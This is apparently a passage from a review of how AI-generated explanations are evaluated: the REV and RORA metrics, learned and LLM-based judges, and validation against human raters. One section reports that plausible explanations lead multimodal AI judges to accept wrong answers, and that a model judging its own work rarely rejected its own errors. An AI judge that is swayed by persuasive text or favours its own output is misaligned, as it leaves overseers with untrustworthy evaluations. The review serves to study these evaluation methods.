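REV, the metric by Chen and colleagues, scores an explanation by how much it helps a model predict the answer. The comparison is with an empty explanation that only turns the question and answer into a statement. For the question of where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Chen and colleagues trained one T5 model to produce the answer from the empty explanation alone, and another to produce it from the empty explanation and the real one together. The score is

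REV = ln(probability of the answer with both) − ln(probability with the empty explanation alone)

Suppose the first model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 60%. If the explanation that cold slows decay raises the probability to 90%, the score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 = 0.41. An explanation that only rewords the statement leaves the probability at 60% and scores zero. One that argues for a cellar might lower it to 30% and score −0.69.

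This calculation fails when the empty explanation reveals the answer. If the first model already gives the answer a probability of 98%, even a perfect explanation can add only ln 1 − ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02. This easily happens with yes-or-no questions, because a statement that Chuck Norris could ride a horse reveals that the answer is yes.

RORA, by Jiang and colleagues, instead compares the explanation with the question alone, and trains the model that does the scoring to ignore giveaway words:

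1. A small, simple model learns to guess the answer from the explanation alone. It is too weak to reason, so it relies on words that give the answer away, and the researchers calculate which words influenced it most.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False", while the rest of the explanation mostly stays the same.
3. The scoring model trains on all of these versions, with the correct answer unchanged. A penalty discourages it from relying on words that help in one version and mislead in another.

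Suppose a model given only the question about Chuck Norris assigns "yes" a probability of 50%. Adding "The answer is True" might raise an ordinary scoring model's probability to 98%, for a score of ln 0.98 − ln 0.5 = 0.67. RORA's scoring model is trained to treat that sentence as unreliable, so its probability might rise only to 52%, for a score of 0.04. If the explanation is instead that Chuck Norris is a person and that people can ride horses, its probability might rise to 56%, for a score of 0.11.

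These made-up probabilities give scores close to the real averages on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts:

| Explanation | Ordinary scoring model | RORA | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.115 | −0.038 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| Restatement of the question and answer | 0.505 | 0.043 | −0.005 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.147 |

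Only RORA scores the facts well above the restatement and the bare answer, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes the score. RORA is less successful on CommonsenseQA, where it gives empty restatements 0.325, not far below the 0.398 it gives the human-written explanations in CoS-E. It gives ECQA's explanations 1.30.

For individual StrategyQA explanations, RORA's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. The explanations came from four models that ranged from excellent to very poor, so part of RORA's correlation may reflect differences between models, such as GPT-4 and Flan-T5, rather than differences between explanations from the same model. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would show whether this is the case. REV did better on ECQA, where Chen and colleagues found that it ranked four sources of explanations in the same order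 as raters.

Neither metric measures whether an explanation is true. REV measures how well the reasoning supports whatever answer the model gave, even if that answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues used it to score the reasoning of two older models, and GPT-3 averaged 0.92 while Google's LaMDA averaged 0.99. Yet GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%.

The scores also depend on the scoring model. When Jiang and colleagues replaced T5 with another model, RORA's score for the human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. A fact that helps a small model may be obvious to a person, so stating it would not make an explanation more convincing to them.

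### Comparing metrics on the same explanations

Yang and colleagues tested four reference-free metrics on their 1,560 rated explanations. One was a larger, 11-billion-parameter version of the SNLI acceptability classifier by Wiegreffe and colleagues. The other three were language models trained to score text and write a critique of it.

| Metric | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Acceptability classifier | 0.484 |
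| Themis | 0.387 |
| Auto-J | 0.123 |
| TigerScore | −0.219 |

TigerScore is an error score, and the paper treats lower values as better, so its negative correlation with human ratings indicates agreement. That agreement was weak, but Auto-J's was weaker.

The acceptability classifier was also the most consistent, with correlations between 0.466 and 0.475 on three tasks. Its advantage probably comes from being trained on people's judgments of explanations, while the others were trained to evaluate many kinds of text.

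Researchers usually want a metric that can rank models, which is a different test. When the 13 models are ranked by average score, the acceptability classifier's ranking has a Spearman correlation of about 0.59 with the human ranking, and Themis's ranking has one of about 0.35. The human raters' average scores for 12 of the models were so close that chance could explain many of the differences in order. Both metrics correctly ranked the one clearly bad model last.

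The paper also reports that models with more accurate answers had higher acceptability scores. This is partly because the researchers gave the classifier the correct answer even when the model had chosen another one, so an explanation that argued well for a wrong answer would score badly.

### AI judges and persuasive explanations

An AI judge needs no special training, because researchers can give it the same question they would give a person. It is less clear whether it can assess an explanation without being misled by it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", first without an explanation for the answer and then with one. The researchers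 repeated the test with 12 judges on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

| Test | Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, 14 judges | Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Main set, 14 judges | Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Main set, 14 judges | Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Objects, 12 judges | Nothing | 73.0% | 13.7% |
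| Objects, 12 judges | Plain explanation | 57.5% | 4.0% |
| Objects, 12 judges | Plain explanation and a red box around the object named | 50.3% | 3.6% |

Plain explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. On the main set, the explanations did not clearly change how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones. Persuasive techniques such as threats had no additional effect on average.

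The judges did respond to the content of the explanations. Generic explanations with no details about the question made them slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from other questions made them much stricter. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for a generic one.

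Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers on the main set when given explanations, although Luna became more lenient on the object questions. Telling judges to be conservative raised rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to explanations alone, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. The gains varied widely between models, and one judge did slightly worse with the conservative instruction.

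Cai and colleagues asked AI judges to mark answers, not to rate explanations. Their results are a strong reason not to show a judge the explanation when it is marking the answer. They are less of a problem for a judge that replaces plausibility raters, because explanations of wrong answers persuade people too, and such a judge should rate highly whatever people find convincing, including some false explanations. The study didn't have people judge the same answers, so it can't show whether the judges were fooled in the same cases as people would be. Palta and colleagues' results suggest that judges might be fooled more than people, since arguments for wrong answers moved models' ratings about twice as far as people's.

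### Whether models agree with people

Other evidence from 2026 favours models over crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Thirteen models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers themselves, all PhD students, followed the same written rules. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the recent models did.

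Texts that were difficult for people were also difficult for models. In the seven studies with higher agreement, models matched one researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other, and 66% when they didn't. Rewriting the rules for one task raised the researchers' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64 and brought several models close to that level.

These tasks only partly resemble rating explanations. The labellers made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a text was about fiscal policy, and a worker who ignored the rules was making a mistake. A plausibility rater is usually supposed to give a personal reaction, so if a crowd worker finds an explanation unconvincing and three PhD students disagree, the worker's rating is valid data about what people find convincing. The results are therefore more relevant to questions with a fairly definite answer, such as whether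 an explanation contains new information, than to ratings of overall acceptability.

Another difficulty is that, on the most subjective task, a model can easily match the human level of agreement without understanding anything about how people react to a text. When Nakamura and colleagues labelled emotive rhetoric, their alpha was −0.022, about what random labels would produce.

### Checking a substitute against people

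One way to validate an AI judge is to put it in a rater's place. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced each person in a group in turn with GPT-4o mini and recalculated alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, each time. The model passed if the average alpha stayed within a margin based on the difference between two groups of people.

| | Film ratings | Truth of political statements |
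|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random answers | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Result for the model | Passed | Failed |

The failure is weak evidence about the model, which changed alpha by only 0.002. Replacing one person in 43 has so little effect that even random answers lowered alpha by only 0.008, well within the margin. The test also treats repeated resamples of the same ratings as independent data, so a researcher could lower the *p*-value by resampling more. The method would be more sensitive in a plausibility study, where replacing one of three ratings changes a third of the data.

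Even when agreement is unchanged, an AI judge that stays near the middle of the scale could make good and bad explanations look more alike than people find them. He et al. found that GPT-4o mini rated political statements this way, avoiding calling them true or false.

A more direct check is whether the judge predicts people's ratings as well as another person would. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, two people's ratings correlate at 0.30, but one person's ratings correlate with the average of three others at 0.41, because averaging reduces noise. A judge compared with a three-person average therefore has to reach 0.41 to match one extra rater. The acceptability classifier's 0.484 would pass if Yang and colleagues' raters were this reliable. The judge and the people must rate the same explanations, and the people must do the work themselves, because undisclosed chatbot use would make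 an AI judge seem to agree with people more than it does.

Checking whether a judge favours its own output also requires human ratings. Suppose people give explanations from models A and B an average of 0.70 each, while A, acting as judge, gives its own 0.82 and B's 0.74. A's scores are higher than the human ratings by 0.12 for its own explanations and 0.04 for B's, so it favours its own by 0.08. Without the human ratings, we couldn't rule out that A's explanations are better.

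The judges in the study by Cai and colleagues included GPT-5.4 mini, which had also written the answers and explanations for the main set. Even when shown no explanations, it rejected only 17.7% of its own wrong answers, the lowest rate of the 14 judges. A model that makes a mistake is likely to make it again when asked to check, so the low rate may not be due to favouritism, but either cause would make a model a poor judge of its own work.

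A metric can also give inflated scores to models trained with its help. Yang and colleagues used a small acceptability classifier to select training examples, then scored the resulting models with the larger version. To test for this bias, they used Themis instead to select examples for one model. The acceptability score was almost the same (0.303 compared with 0.307), which suggests that selecting examples with the classifier had not inflated it.

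A judge validated on explanations from one set of models may not be accurate on explanations from the next. The training data for a classifier built on GPT-3's explanations includes many that are thin or ungrammatical, but few that are long, polished and subtly wrong. Researchers who evaluate a new model should have people rate a random sample of its explanations, then correct the judge's average score by the difference between its ratings and theirs on that sample. If the judge's scores average 0.78 over 5,000 explanations, but on a sample of 200 they average 0.76 and people's ratings average 0.65, the corrected score is 0.78 − 0.11 = 0.67.

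How much human work this saves depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with people's ratings. With the best weighting, and many more explanations scored by the judge than by people, the number of human-rated explanations needed for the same precision falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. If 1,000 were needed without the judge, a metric with BERTScore's correlation of 0.293 would reduce that to about 914, a correlation of 0.484 to about 766, and a correlation of 0.80 to 360. Most of the metrics described here would therefore save little human work.

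### What the score means when no person is asked

An acceptability classifier's score predicts how a particular group of people would vote. For the SNLI classifier, that group was 14 Mechanical Turk workers in 2021. The classifier's standards stay fixed, while real readers may become harder to impress as they see more fluent AI text. REV and RORA scores measure how much an explanation helps another model predict an answer, not how people would react to it. An untested AI judge's verdict may or may not match what people would think.

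Calling all of these "plausibility" hides the difference. "Predicted plausibility" would be accurate for a judge that researchers have checked against people, provided they report which people and what kind of explanations they used.

A better-informed judge can also be worse at predicting plausibility. A strong model would probably notice that a 1,948 km wall is too short to connect Los Angeles and Chicago and give that explanation a low score, while hurried raters might accept it. The model would be right about the error, but its score would underestimate how convincing people find the explanation. Researchers who want to catch such errors should have the judge rate correctness and report the scores as correctness.
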